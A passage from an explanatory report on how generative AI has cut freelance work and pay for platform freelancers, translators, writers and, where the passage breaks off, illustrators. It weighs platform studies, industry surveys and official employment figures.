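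The sample also leaves out people who closed their accounts before March 2026 and anyone who first found work on Upwork after 2022. Those newcomers include the low-priced beginners with AI tools who should have gained the most if the theory is right. Siddiq and Zhang could reconstruct freelancers' reputations quarter by quarter, but the rest of each profile is as it stood in March 2026. A translator who cut her rate from $40 to $25 in 2024 therefore counts as a $25 translator from 2021 onwards.

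Siddiq and Zhang argue that such cuts were uncommon. The rates freelancers posted in 2026 correlated closely (0.85) with what the same people had earned per hour before ChatGPT. An individual's hourly pay typically varied by about $8 over the five years, while posted rates varied by about $46 between freelancers. This is some evidence that hourly pay did not collapse for freelancers who stayed. But it covers only hourly contracts, which were 39% of the total, and averages all trades, so it could hide a substantial fall in translation or writing.

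The 7.0% fall in contracts is also much smaller than the 20 to 30% fall in writing posts by mid-2023, partly because Siddiq and Zhang used the logarithm of contracts plus one. Like the scale in Hui and colleagues' study, this measure understates losses among people with little work. For a freelancer who normally gets one contract a quarter, the estimate means a loss of about 14%.

The study also does not cover the effect of image generators on artists. Its exposure scores measure what a language model can do, so graphic design scores zero and illustration 0.05 out of 1. Designers and illustrators are therefore in the comparison group.

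### Reputation and written applications

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), a study of how clients on Freelancer.com chose among applicants, suggests that reputation came to matter more and the written application less. Among the applications that clients considered, an applicant whose reputation was one standard deviation lower (roughly the gap between an average applicant and a clearly good one) would have had to bid about $29 less to compensate before language models, and about $46 less in projects posted after late March 2024. For the same difference in how well the application fitted the job, the amount fell from about $27 to $16.

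A tailored application used to show that the freelancer had read the post and wanted the work, but a chatbot can now write one in seconds. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com's AI tool for writing application letters. According to Siddiq and Zhang's summary, the letters became better tailored, but tailoring became a weaker predictor of which freelancers would hear back from the client. Individual freelancers may still gain from using AI. In Galdin and Silbert's data, AI-written applications did somewhat better than others with the same bid, reputation and degree of tailoring.

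The two accounts of reputation can be reconciled. Most likely, a good reputation still helps a freelancer beat other applicants to a job but cannot replace the jobs that clients no longer post. Galdin and Silbert avoid the main weakness of the 7.8% figure by comparing people who applied for posted jobs, so a fall in the number of translation jobs does not make a translator's ratings look less valuable. But theirs is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on Freelancer.com could account for some of the difference.

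### How freelancers responded

Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Shun Yiu, Robert Seamans and Manav Raj that followed 312,143 freelancers on a large global platform, month by month. Those who had been active at least three months before ChatGPT's release submitted 51 to 62% fewer bids afterwards, and the drop lasted for nearly a year. Some of the drop is probably ordinary turnover, as among the firms whose spending Stevens tracked. Total earnings and contracts on the platform held steady, which is consistent with newcomers taking some of the work.

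Established copywriters and translators, whose work was shrinking, were much more likely than established freelancers in other fields to move into entirely new categories. Liu and colleagues similarly found that writers had started bidding for programming jobs, according to a summary by Latif (2026) in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*.

In software and data analysis, demand held up better but the number of bidders rose, especially from abroad. Raj and his co-authors suggest that AI helped these newcomers overcome gaps in language or formal training. Established freelancers in these fields made a smaller share of their bids on jobs worth more than $1,000 and a larger share on low-priced and mid-priced ones, and the most skilled shifted the most. This pattern is consistent with AI narrowing the gap between skilled and unskilled workers, although skilled programmers might also bid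 for small jobs because AI has made them quick to finish.

Copywriters who turned to ChatGPT content jobs also faced heavy competition, and these jobs were the worst-paid part of the new market for AI work. Zhu and colleagues sorted Freelancer.com posts that mention ChatGPT by what the client wanted. Posts asking freelancers to produce content with it drew a median of 45 bids each, while posts asking them to build it into software drew 23 and had average budgets roughly three to four times as high.

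Zhu and colleagues also report that freelancers who bid on AI-related jobs had average ratings more than five times as high as those of freelancers who did not. This is weak evidence of greater skill, because they had also bid for work from nearly 50 times as many clients on average, which gave them many more chances to come across an AI-related post and to earn a rating.

### Lower pay for people who use AI

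A freelancer who uses AI to work faster may be paid less because of it. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments in which people decided how much to pay a worker who had or had not used AI. They offered a designer $33 with AI and $47 without, a difference of 30%. When real bonuses went to gig workers, the averages were $2.28 with AI and $3.27 without, also a 30% difference.

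*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the series, which had grown to 13 studies with 4,956 participants by March 2026. The pay reduction appeared across different tasks and forms of payment, regardless of how good participants thought the output was. Participants paid less because they believed the worker had put in less effort and contributed less of the central idea. Workers who kept control of the main creative decisions recovered most of the difference. Contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced the difference.

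These experiments probably overstate the penalty in ordinary freelance jobs, where the parties usually agree the price beforehand and the client may never learn that the freelancer used AI. The findings still give freelancers a reason to keep quiet about using it, and some seem to know this. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), researchers asked platform workers whether feedback on their work should mention how much they had relied on AI, and about 30% asked to leave it out.

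The penalty is compatible with the larger budgets that Chin and colleagues found for AI-related posts on Upwork, because those clients had asked for AI skills. The participants in Kim and colleagues' studies were paying for ordinary work and learned that AI had done part of it.

### What Upwork's own figures imply

The *Future Workforce Index* (Upwork, 2026), published in July, includes some of the few direct figures on earnings per job. In a category it calls generative AI and creative production, freelancers started 90% more contracts than a year earlier but earned 13% less on each. Total earnings in the category therefore rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65).

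Upwork does not say how many freelancers shared the money, so it is unclear whether individual freelancers gained. If their number doubled, the average freelancer's earnings in the category fell by about 17%. Some of the 65% growth may also have moved over from older categories, because clients now describe ordinary design and writing jobs in terms of AI.

A 13% fall in earnings per contract can mean higher or lower hourly pay, depending on how much time AI saves. A $100 job that takes five hours pays $20 an hour. If the price falls to $87 and AI cuts the time to four hours, the job pays $21.75 an hour. If checking the output keeps the time at five hours, it pays $17.40. Hourly pay for translators who correct machine output at a reduced rate per word also depends on how long the work takes.

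Upwork's explanation is that routine AI work is losing value and complex work is gaining it. It reports that earnings rose 45% for freelancers doing more complex work with AI. In established professional fields where experts use AI, it found that the volume of work rose 72% and earnings rose 22%. It also says freelancers doing AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't use AI. These conclusions suit Upwork's commercial interest in AI-related hiring. The 13% fall is somewhat more credible because it doesn't suit that interest.

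The 34% in particular is a poor guide to how much more a writer or designer could earn by taking up AI, because it can reflect differences in trade and experience. A programmer who builds AI tools would have earned more than a typical copywriter anyway. When Chin and colleagues compared work within the same category, posted hourly rates were barely higher for AI-related work.

The academic studies neither confirm nor rule out a premium for complex work. In the trades most exposed to language models, Siddiq and Zhang found that demand moved away from freelancers with strong profiles and high rates, which is hard to reconcile with a general premium for expertise. But they count contracts, not the pay for each one, so a consultant with fewer, larger contracts would appear to have lost work. The complex work Upwork describes may also be mostly outside translation and writing. Testing Upwork's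 claim would require following the same freelancers within one trade before and after they took up complex work.

### Freelancers in Bangladesh and Kenya

Platform studies can measure a fall in demand, but not how clients negotiate lower prices. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Most were students, and 18 supported their families partly or entirely. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work, with 13 in both groups. Eleven of the 16 who said AI was replacing work expected the losses to fall mainly on others, such as beginners, people who don't update their skills, or those in another trade.

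One former graphic designer said that freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, and that people were now doing it for $1 to $3. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who undercut each other, then template sites such as Canva, and AI. He had moved into academic writing, the kind of work the Kenyan ghostwriters had lost.

A freelancer in search engine optimisation and social media described clients who offer less and say, "I can do this with AI, too." This threat can lower the price even if the client never carries it out or is wrong about what AI can do. Job-post data would not show this effect, because the client still hires someone.

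Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but when everyone can finish the work faster, the market price falls and much of the gain passes to clients. The idea is plausible, but Hasan presents it as a proposition for others to test. Only three of the 30 freelancers in the study described price pressure directly, and none said that using AI had lowered their own prices. Hasan recruited the 30 participants through personal contacts and Facebook groups.

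Latif surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them between January and July 2024. Writers were the most worried about losing work to AI, averaging 2.44 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Web and software developers averaged 2.00, virtual assistants 1.76 and transcribers 1.28. Latif had also built a model that used GPT-4 to score the characteristics of each task. It ranked writers as the least vulnerable of the four groups, partly because AI could save them unpaid time on proposals. The fall in job posts for writing on the large platforms suggests that the writers' worry was more accurate than the model's ranking.

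The freelancers who used AI least tended to worry most, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance. One developer said writing work had dropped at first, but some clients then came back for editing after finding quality problems. Another freelancer, who runs a small firm, said his team could now build three websites in a week instead of a month.

The Kenyan freelancers with more years on the platforms were not measurably more confident of finding enough work over the next six months. Those who felt in control of their workload and satisfied with their finances were more confident. With only 51 people in that analysis, though, Latif could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

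## How much work and income have translators lost?

In surveys outside the freelance platforms, between a third and just over two fifths of translators report losing work or income. The size of the average loss is much less clear, because most surveys record only whether work has fallen. Written translation for businesses seems to have declined most, while medical translation and interpreting (translating speech) have held up better. In the United States, demand for translators began to weaken more than ten years before ChatGPT.

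### American jobs and Google Translate

In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) estimate how machine translation affected translators' jobs in 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Google Translate as a phone app. They compared the number of employed translators in each area with local interest in Google Translate. Translator employment grew less where Google Translate spread faster, by about 0.7 percentage points for each extra percentage point of use.

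A simple comparison of this kind can mislead because a city with many recent immigrants may use Google Translate more and also hire more interpreters for its courts and hospitals, which would hide some of the damage. In the research paper behind the article, Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects Google Translate use in an area but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They found the same result.

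An account of the study for Convoco puts the total at about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023, or a little over 2,000 a year. Most of these are jobs that would have existed if employment had kept growing, so the figure does not mean that 28,000 translators were out of work. Most of the estimated loss also predates generative AI, since ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of the period. The study measures interest in a different product, not ChatGPT.

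The direction of the effect is more certain than its total size. Translators did worse in areas that used more machine translation than in areas that used less, but calculating a national total also requires an estimate of how they would have done with none at all. The study's estimate is also probably too small, because translators work remotely. When a company in New York switches to machine translation, the translator who loses the order may live in Ohio, and the study would not connect that loss with New York's use of Google Translate.

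The timing fits the US figures in *How AI has de-skilled translation*, an article on FT中文网, the Financial Times's Chinese site. The number of interpreters and translators rose steeply until about 2010 and then almost stopped growing. Their pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked at about the same time. The article identifies a second turning point with the arrival of language models.

### European freelancers from 2023 to 2026

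The European Language Industry Survey shows freelancers becoming steadily less hopeful after early 2022. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2023* (2023) found that they were already worried about their market. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2024* (2024), in which 919 freelancers in 49 countries took part, was the first round in which they reported an overall fall in both the amount of work and its price. They still expected a recovery. The share who thought their work would grow in 2024 was 12 percentage points higher than the share who thought it would shrink, compared with a gap of 26 points in early 2022.

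The expected recovery did not come in 2024. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), 654 freelancers rated the change in their activity that year at an average of −0.31, on a scale from −2 (strong decrease) to +2 (strong increase). Prices fell again, and freelancers expected them to fall further in 2025. The share expecting more work exceeded the share expecting less by 2 points, a smaller margin than before.

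A score of −0.31 cannot be turned into a percentage of work lost, because different sets of answers can produce it. If 45 out of 100 freelancers reported a decrease, 14 an increase and the rest no change, the score would be −0.31 and many translators would have lost a little work. The score would be the same if 20 reported a strong decrease, 9 an increase and the rest no change, but then a fifth of them would have lost a lot.

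Half of the translation agencies in the same survey said their revenue fell in 2024, by an average of 19%, and 18% said it rose, by an average of 16%. If revenue at the others stayed level, the average change per agency was a fall of about 7% (0.50 × 19 − 0.18 × 16 ≈ 6.6). This average gives every agency equal weight, and most of them were small. The largest international agencies had flat revenue in 2024, according to an industry index that ELIS Research cites. Freelancers rated the year slightly better than agencies did, so an average loss of several percent is plausible for them too, but that is a guess.

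The share of freelancers in the survey who earned enough from their work fell only slightly, but fewer than half still thought freelancing was viable in the long term, and 23% were considering giving it up. Their fears may have exceeded their actual losses. Or the translators who had lost the most may have stopped responding, since the survey had 265 fewer respondents than the year before and part-timers made up a much smaller share of them.

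Freelancers complained most about large agencies, which pushed for lower prices and rarely negotiated. Many wanted to replace agency work with direct clients, but few managed it. Direct clients' share of freelancers' business fell from 45% to 41% in 2023 and recovered only to 42% in 2024. By 2024, freelancers and agencies were using machine translation in more than half of their work, and freelancers blamed much of their lost income on the move to correcting its output.

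ELIS Research warns that its data reflect opinions and "the general mood of the market". In 2025, 152 of the 654 freelancers came from France, so a bad year there would lower the European average considerably.

The latest round appeared in March 2026. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) relays its findings that European translators again reported less work, but that business in entertainment, arts and culture picked up.

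### How many translators blame AI

In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income, according to The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024). Seventy-seven percent expected it to reduce their future income.

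More translators reported losing income than losing work, so at least 7% must have earned less without losing any work. Lower rates would explain this, as would clients replacing translation jobs with lower-paid correction jobs, and neither change would show up in a count of jobs.

Only about 6% of the union's members took part in the survey, and only some of these were translators. The translation agency BeTranslated, citing the trade magazine The Bookseller, reports 787 respondents from all the union's creative professions, and Cambrian News puts the total membership at 12,500. If 150 of the respondents were translators, the 36% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points in either direction, not counting any bias in who chose to answer.

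(Cambrian News was still quoting the survey two years later, but with "over a quarter" reporting lower income. BeTranslated's figure of four in ten agrees with the 43%, which is the better one to use.)

A Belgian survey found a similar share of translators doing worse, but its overall results were less gloomy. The Belgian translators' association, CBTI, asked 114 members how their turnover had changed between 2023 and 2024. Just over a third reported a fall, 31.6% reported no change and slightly fewer reported a rise. Some self-employed people have a worse year than the one before even in a healthy market, so a third with falling turnover is not alarming when nearly as many are growing. The British survey asked only about damage from AI, so its results don't include translators who gained work in the same period.

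The Quebec survey shows that translators outside Europe are worried too. In November and December 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's translators' association to take the survey, and 175 completed it. Most translated from English into French, two languages that AI handles well, and almost half had worked for more than 20 years. Just over half were freelancers, and most of the rest worked for agencies. Many said they had lost work or clients to AI tools. Many also had clients who now insisted on such tools, but fewer were sure that any client had come back after a bad experience with AI.

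Of the 197 respondents who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% said they were thinking of it and 17.8% were undecided. Bowker and Rodrigues find this somewhat starker than in Britain, where 66% of translators in a 2025 survey said they would stay for at least five more years. But the two surveys asked different questions, and a translator might plan to leave within five years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement.

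The Quebec figure is also higher than the 23% of European freelancers who were considering giving up, but the samples are small enough that the gap could be due to chance. The rise over time is more striking, as only 9% of translators were considering a change of career in a 2022 French survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite.

Quebec translators' overall feelings about AI were more mixed than these answers suggest. Of the 307 who answered the opening question, 44% had mixed feelings about its use in translation, more than a quarter felt positive and just over a fifth felt negative. More than a third of these 307 dropped out before the question about leaving. If translators with little at stake were less willing to finish a 45-minute questionnaire, the 29.4% is too high.

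### The EU and other public buyers

Public institutions used to be among the safest clients, because laws on official languages oblige them to translate. Irish became a fully recognised official language of the European Union in 2022. In *The Art of Translation reduced to Data*, an Irish-language translator describes this as "a rather privileged position" for a European freelancer. But one Irish-language translator reported losing about 70% of their income when EU work dried up.

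A 70% loss of income reflects dependence on one buyer as much as total demand for translation. Losing a single client can cut a freelancer's income by 70% only if that client provided at least 70% of it. A colleague with ten clients could lose the same EU contract with little effect on their income.

Still, institutions appear to have sent out less work. ELIS Research also surveyed 71 language departments, the units that handle translation inside companies and public bodies. In 2024, departments in international public bodies, the group that includes the EU institutions, outsourced even less than the year before. Yet their workload grew more than that of other departments, and they reported no significant staff cuts. The most likely explanation is that machine translation allowed existing staff to do more of the work themselves. But few international bodies responded, so this is weak evidence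 about the EU as a whole.

National agencies also became more reluctant to outsource. The share of all departments that did not want to outsource translation or post-editing rose from about 20% to 50%, and most of those departments were national agencies. National agencies also made up more of the sample than before, which probably explains some of the rise.

Staff numbers inside the departments were falling too. Among all departments, 32% reported a decrease in 2024 and 10% reported an increase. The average department size fell from 128 people to 82, but the median stayed at 18. The average could have fallen only because a few very large departments did not answer in 2025, so the 32% is a better guide than the change in the average.

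Bowker and Rodrigues note that Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut its workforce by a quarter by 2030.

### Interpreting and written translation

Before generative AI arrived, interpreters were in a somewhat stronger position than translators. In early 2022, 20% of interpreters surveyed in Europe needed other work to supplement their earnings, compared with 31% of translators, according to Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022* (2022). Three years later, ELIS Research cited reports that agencies specialising in interpreting and audiovisual work were thriving while small translation agencies were shrinking.

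Chinese figures are consistent with this. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?"; 樊, 2026) reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. Peng cited the Chinese translation industry's 2026 report, in which 73% of buyers needed on-site interpreting, 60% needed written translation and 52.4% wanted AI translation. These percentages do not measure how much of each service buyers ordered.

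Interpreters have also lost some work. In 虎嗅网's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026) ("Young translators' narrow road"), four Chinese translators describe their market. Anna, who founded a small translation company in 2017, estimates that AI has removed at least 20% of interpreting orders. Small and medium-sized conferences that used to hire interpreters now show automatic captions instead. Clients still want a human for confidential meetings, business negotiations and discussions with many audience questions, and Anna charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan (over $1,000) a day for this work.

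Written translation lost more. Anna remembers rates of 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters for top-quality work, and says most clients now accept no more than 150 to 200. This overstates the fall for the average translator, because it compares the best past rates with ordinary current ones. Rates at the bottom of the market are a fairer comparison. Pan Ting, who translates patents, says beginners earned 80 to 120 yuan in 2019, and offers of 30 to 40 yuan are now common. This comparison is also imperfect, because some of the lowest-paid jobs now involve correcting AI output.

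Translators in China also faced problems unrelated to AI. The pandemic halved the yearly income of Anna's company, from between 700,000 and 800,000 yuan to between 300,000 and 400,000, and foreign firms then scaled back their Chinese operations. Since 2023 the company's income has recovered to between 600,000 and 700,000 yuan a year, even as AI translation has spread. Anna credits medical work, which is in steady demand because of drug approvals and overseas inspections.

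According to the article, the cruellest result of the decline is that beginners can no longer work their way into the profession. Newcomers used to learn by working at small trade fairs and translating simple documents. Those jobs now pay very little or go to AI, while clients with important meetings want someone with five or ten years' experience.

### Technical, legal and literary translation

The European survey only partly supports the usual advice that translators who fear AI should specialise. Healthcare and government were the leading sectors for freelancers in 2024. But legal and financial translation, which both require expert knowledge, were among the worst sectors for activity. Legal work's share of freelancers' business fell from 11% to 8%.

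One possible reason is that "legal translation" covers very different jobs. A company that only wants to know what a foreign contract contains can use machine translation, but a court usually needs a certified translation that someone is responsible for. Some agencies in the survey expected demand for sworn translation to grow, although legal work as a whole was doing badly.

The figures for technical work are harder to interpret. Manufacturing's share of freelancers' business dropped from 9% to 4% in a single year, but part of the drop, though only part, came from ELIS Research adding new categories, including chemical engineering and the environment, that covered some work previously counted as manufacturing. Patents may be a partial exception to the decline. Pan Ting still translates them by hand because they contain trade secrets and the originals often contain mistakes.

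Art and culture, education, and marketing all did better than average in the European survey in 2024. Peng says that no reputable publisher would print a raw machine translation of a book, but publishers could still use fewer translators or pay them less. Translators in the Society of Authors survey, many of whom probably translate books, were reporting losses by early 2024.

Book translators can lose their work to AI too, as Nicholas Bennett did. He translated Japanese and French books into English for almost three decades, until the technology improved so much that the work dried up, according to The Star's *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector* (2026). In 2024 he took a job in Ireland with Covalen, an outsourcing company that moderates content and helps train AI models for Meta. Two years later, aged 61, he was among about 700 people whose jobs Covalen was cutting.

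German literary translators' real pay began falling before AI could have had much effect. According to the income report of their association, VdÜ (2026), the average fee per standard page rose by only 2.9% between 2020 and 2023, while money lost almost 17% of its purchasing power. If that means prices rose by 17%, the real fee fell by about 12% (1.029 / 1.17 ≈ 0.88), so a translator who produced as many pages in 2023 as in 2020 would have earned that much less in real terms without losing any work to AI.

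### Why official counts look better than the surveys

Michigan Public (2024) reported in June 2024, shortly after the Society of Authors published its survey, that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". The report and the survey could both be right, because employment counts still include translators who have lost much of their work.

American counts also put interpreters and translators in one occupation. If there were 50,000 of each, an 8% rise in interpreters and an 8% fall in translators would leave the published total unchanged. Demand for interpreting has held up better than demand for written translation, so the combined count probably understates translators' losses.

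The contrast is sharpest in China. Peng put the number of people working in translation at about 6.87 million, growing by 0.9% a year, but the industry's output fell in 2025, so more people were sharing less money. Peng warned against too much pessimism because the official output figure leaves out technology companies that now sell AI translation. Total spending on translation may therefore have held steady or grown. But the money spent on software does not go to translators, and the same industry report found that almost 30% of translation tasks now involved no human work.

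Employment counts also lag, because many translators stay in the profession for a while with less work before they find something else. Bennett could have been counted as a translator until he joined Covalen in 2024, even if he was translating very few books by then.

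## How much work have freelance writers lost outside the platforms?

There is no reliable total for the work lost. The clearest survey result comes from the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (2025), in which 39% of British novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income. Part of the lost income was from side jobs such as copywriting and translation. Freelancers who write marketing copy and web content probably lost the most, but outside the platforms the evidence for this is mainly personal accounts. Official US figures show about 10% fewer writers and authors in 2024 than in 2022, but the figures are too rough to confirm a fall of that size.

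### Marketing copy and web content

A business can now write much of its own web copy with a chatbot. On freelance platforms, content-writing posts fell most steeply for short pages built from facts the client already had, and clients who hire writers directly have the same reason to stop paying for such pages. They still have reason to hire a writer to find something out, for instance by interviewing customers, or to decide what the company should say.

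A copywriter can lose most of a client's money well before losing the client. Take a hypothetical copywriter with a retainer of £1,000 a month for five blog posts:

| Stage | Monthly work | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 posts at £200 | £1,000 |
| Fewer briefs | 3 posts at £200 | £600 |
| Lower rates | 3 posts at £150 | £450 |
| AI drafts to edit | 3 drafts at £60 | £180 |
| End of the retainer | None | £0 |

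By the fourth row, the copywriter's assignments have fallen by 40% and income by 82%. Counting assignments would show less than half of the loss, and a survey only about whether the copywriter had lost any clients would show none of it.

The journalist Brian Merchant's series *AI Killed My Job* collects accounts from workers affected by AI. The December 2025 instalment on copywriters contains 12 accounts, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (2025). One copywriter had looked forward to a full career and to providing jobs for others, but was "relegated to someone who edits AI" output (the fourth row of the table). The copywriter describes this as dehumanising and as a lasting blow to their self-worth.

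These accounts can't show how common such losses are. All 12 copywriters had suffered badly, but a series with that title attracts people who have, rather than copywriters with plenty of work. The accounts are more useful for showing what a loss involves, including the move from writing to editing, which job statistics don't record.

Some support comes from people who were not answering a call for stories about lost jobs. Clementine Collett, who ran the Cambridge survey, says most authors rely on other income such as freelance copywriting or translation, and that this work is "rapidly drying up". Clients may find it easier to drop novelists who write copy part-time than full-time copywriters, so the novelists' experience could be worse than that of copywriters in general.

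Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*, on a 2025 study of British creative workers, also reports lower earnings and less job security among freelancers and the self-employed. Women reported losing more revenue than men did. But the study is a poor guide to copywriting because it covers the creative industries in general and identifies translation as one of the worst-affected fields.

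### Journalism

Freelance journalists were losing customers before ChatGPT. In *Editors*, part of the US government's guide to occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects fewer editing jobs at newspapers and magazines because print is losing ground to other media. Senior editors there plan the budgets and negotiate contracts with freelancers, and a shrinking publication has less to spend on freelancers whether or not it uses AI.

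The number of jobs for journalists in the United States fell slowly from 49,800 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Careers in Reading*, to 49,300 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *Washington Employment Trends*. The latter projects 47,400 jobs for 2034. A 1% drop in a year doesn't suggest a sudden collapse, but publications usually cut freelancers before staff, so freelancers may have lost more work.

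A newsroom can use a chatbot to turn a press release into a short news item or cut an agency report to length, but not to sit through a court hearing or persuade a reluctant source to talk. Freelancers who mostly rewrite existing material are therefore at greater risk of losing work than those who report, but the job counts can't be used to test this because they put both groups in one occupation.

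### Technical and business writing

Technical writers produce manuals, how-to guides and similar documents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Writers* gives their number in the United States as 46,400 in 2025, with a projected increase of only about 400 by 2035. The bureau expects new products to keep creating work, but says AI tools may slow job growth by making each writer more productive.

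Most of these writers are employees. The freelancers among them get short assignments, such as documenting a new product, and they could lose work even if the number of employees stays level. If AI lets a company's own writers finish a manual in half the time, the company can bring in-house the manuals it used to send to freelancers, as international public bodies seem to have done with translation in 2024.

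An engineer with a chatbot can probably write a page of frequently asked questions about an established product. Documenting a new product is harder, because the technical writer's job includes studying samples and questioning the designers, and nobody has yet written text a model could draw on. Work on ordinary business reports and proposals is likely to be more at risk than either, since the client often knows the subject and mainly wants help with the wording.

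### Books

A novelist's client is usually a publisher, but the losses novelists report don't come mainly from publishers replacing them. Between February and May 2025, Collett surveyed 258 published novelists, of whom 90% published through publishing houses and 10% self-published. She also surveyed 32 literary agents and 42 people who work in fiction publishing.

While 39% of novelists said they had already lost income, 85% expected AI to reduce their income in future, so at least 46% expected to lose income but had not yet lost any. Just over half (51%) thought AI was likely to replace their work as fiction writers entirely. The 85% and 51% figures are forecasts and don't measure income already lost.

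Worry about AI is much more common than reported loss of work. *A Brave New World* is a report by ALCS, the British society that collects payments for writers when others use their work. In it, the novelist Joanne Harris says that every author, translator, illustrator and editor she has spoken to since 2022 has expressed concern about AI.

*The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) gives several reasons why novelists have already lost income. They face competition from AI-generated books, and some have found imitations on sale under their own names. Some also described bad online reviews that muddled the names and characters in their books, which they took as a sign that AI had written the reviews.

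Some of these losses are easier to trace than others. A novelist who also writes copy knows which client has left and can often find out why. But they can't tell when a reader has bought an AI-generated thriller instead of one of theirs, and a novel can sell poorly for many other reasons. The 39% combines losses people observed with losses they inferred.

The Cambridge figure is only slightly below the 43% of translators who reported lower income because of AI in the Society of Authors' 2024 survey. That is surprising, because a chatbot can translate a business document far more easily than it can write a novel. The novelists' side jobs probably explain much of the similarity, and the Cambridge survey took place about a year later.

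If the 258 respondents were a random sample, the 39% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The figure would be too high if novelists who were angry about AI were more likely to answer, as they may have been; 59% said they knew that companies had trained AI on their work without permission or payment. But the survey is a year and a half old, and more novelists may have lost income since.

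The 39% figure doesn't measure how much money each writer lost. The sums may be small, but authors' incomes are also low. The University of Cambridge cites a median of £7,000 for British authors in 2022. An author earning that much would lose 17% of their income if they lost a copywriting client who paid them £1,200 a year. Few novelists were using AI to write faster and make up the difference. Two thirds never used it, and the rest mainly used it for tasks such as looking up information.

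People can now try to make a book without a writer, using programs such as Squibler and Qyx AI Book Creator that draft full-length books. The publishing platform Spines uses AI for work such as cover design. In a survey that included agents and publishers, respondents considered romance authors most at risk, with 66% calling them "extremely threatened", compared with 61% for thriller authors and 60% for crime authors.

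The novelist Tracy Chevalier worries that publishers will also turn to AI. An AI-generated novel needs no advance or royalties and is quicker to produce, so she thinks a publisher driven mainly by profit would almost inevitably choose it. By her reasoning, the only obstacle is whether readers will buy the result. But a publisher needs to sell something others can't easily copy, and if anyone can generate a passable romance, a publisher's version isn't worth much. At least one publisher, Kevin Duffy of the small literary press Bluemoose Books, plans to stamp the press's covers to show that its books are free of AI.

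### What the official figures cover

The latest US figures for writers and editors are below. The unemployment rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. The job counts for writers and journalists come from O*NET OnLine, and the other job counts come from the bureau's guide to occupations.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change to 2035 | Unemployment in 2025 |
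|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 135,400 (2024) | +4% (2024 to 2034) | 8.5% |
| Editors | 105,000 | −1% | 3.8% |
| Technical writers | 46,400 | +1% | 6.0% |
| Journalists | 49,300 (2024) | −4% (2024 to 2034) | 6.5% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors* lists 151,200 writers and authors for 2022 and 150,700 for 2023. O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends* gives 135,400 for 2024, a fall of 10% in one year. The drop could be an effect of ChatGPT, but the count barely changed in 2023, when writing posts on freelance platforms were already falling fast. Some of the drop may also be noise.

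These counts include the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them through a household survey and combines the results with figures from employers, according to its *Employment Projections Data Overview*. Many writers and authors are self-employed, so their total depends heavily on the small number of writers in the households surveyed.

Taken alone, the household survey shows 256,000 writers and authors in the labour force, of whom 22,000 were unemployed and 234,000 were at work. The number at work is about 73% higher than the official job count for 2024. One likely reason is that an employee may call herself a writer in the survey while her employer lists her as a marketing specialist.

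Writers' unemployment rate was 8.5%, about twice the 4.3% rate for all American workers. The writers' rate leaves out most of the losses that freelancers describe, because those who have lost only part of their work count as employed. A high rate in a single year also does not show that AI caused it.

Editors did much better, at 3.8%. This fits the platform evidence that demand for editing held up, but it is weak evidence about self-employed editors, who hold only 9% of the jobs.

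Pay figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics don't show whether freelance writers are earning less, because the bureau doesn't collect pay data from the self-employed. The median wage for writers and authors rose from $73,690 in May 2023 to $76,910 in May 2025, but that median covers only employees.

The bureau projected that the number of writers would grow 4% between 2022 and 2032, and it now projects 4% growth between 2024 and 2034. But the newer projection starts from a lower count and would bring the total only to 140,300, well below the 2022 figure. The bureau warns that projections for single occupations are prone to error, and this one covers an unusually mixed group. O*NET OnLine has no separate national job count for poets, lyricists and creative writers, so it uses the total for all writers and authors. That total also includes copywriters, whose jobs could fall steeply without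 changing the published figure much if other kinds of writing grew.

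## How much work have illustrators, photographers and designers lost?

In the latest British surveys, 46% of illustrators and 58% of photographers say they have lost work to generative AI. The share of illustrators has risen quickly, and most of those who could estimate their loss put it at £2,500 or more in a year. Photographers reported an average loss of £34,900, but that figure is much less reliable because it seems to be based on answers from only about 30 people. A far larger Japanese survey found that a much smaller share of artists had lost income. The evidence on designers is limited but less negative.

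### Illustrators in Britain

The Association of Illustrators (AOI) surveyed 549 British illustrators in 2026. Of these, 46% said they had lost a job because the client chose to use AI, up from 32% in 2025 (Corrêa de Brito, 2026).

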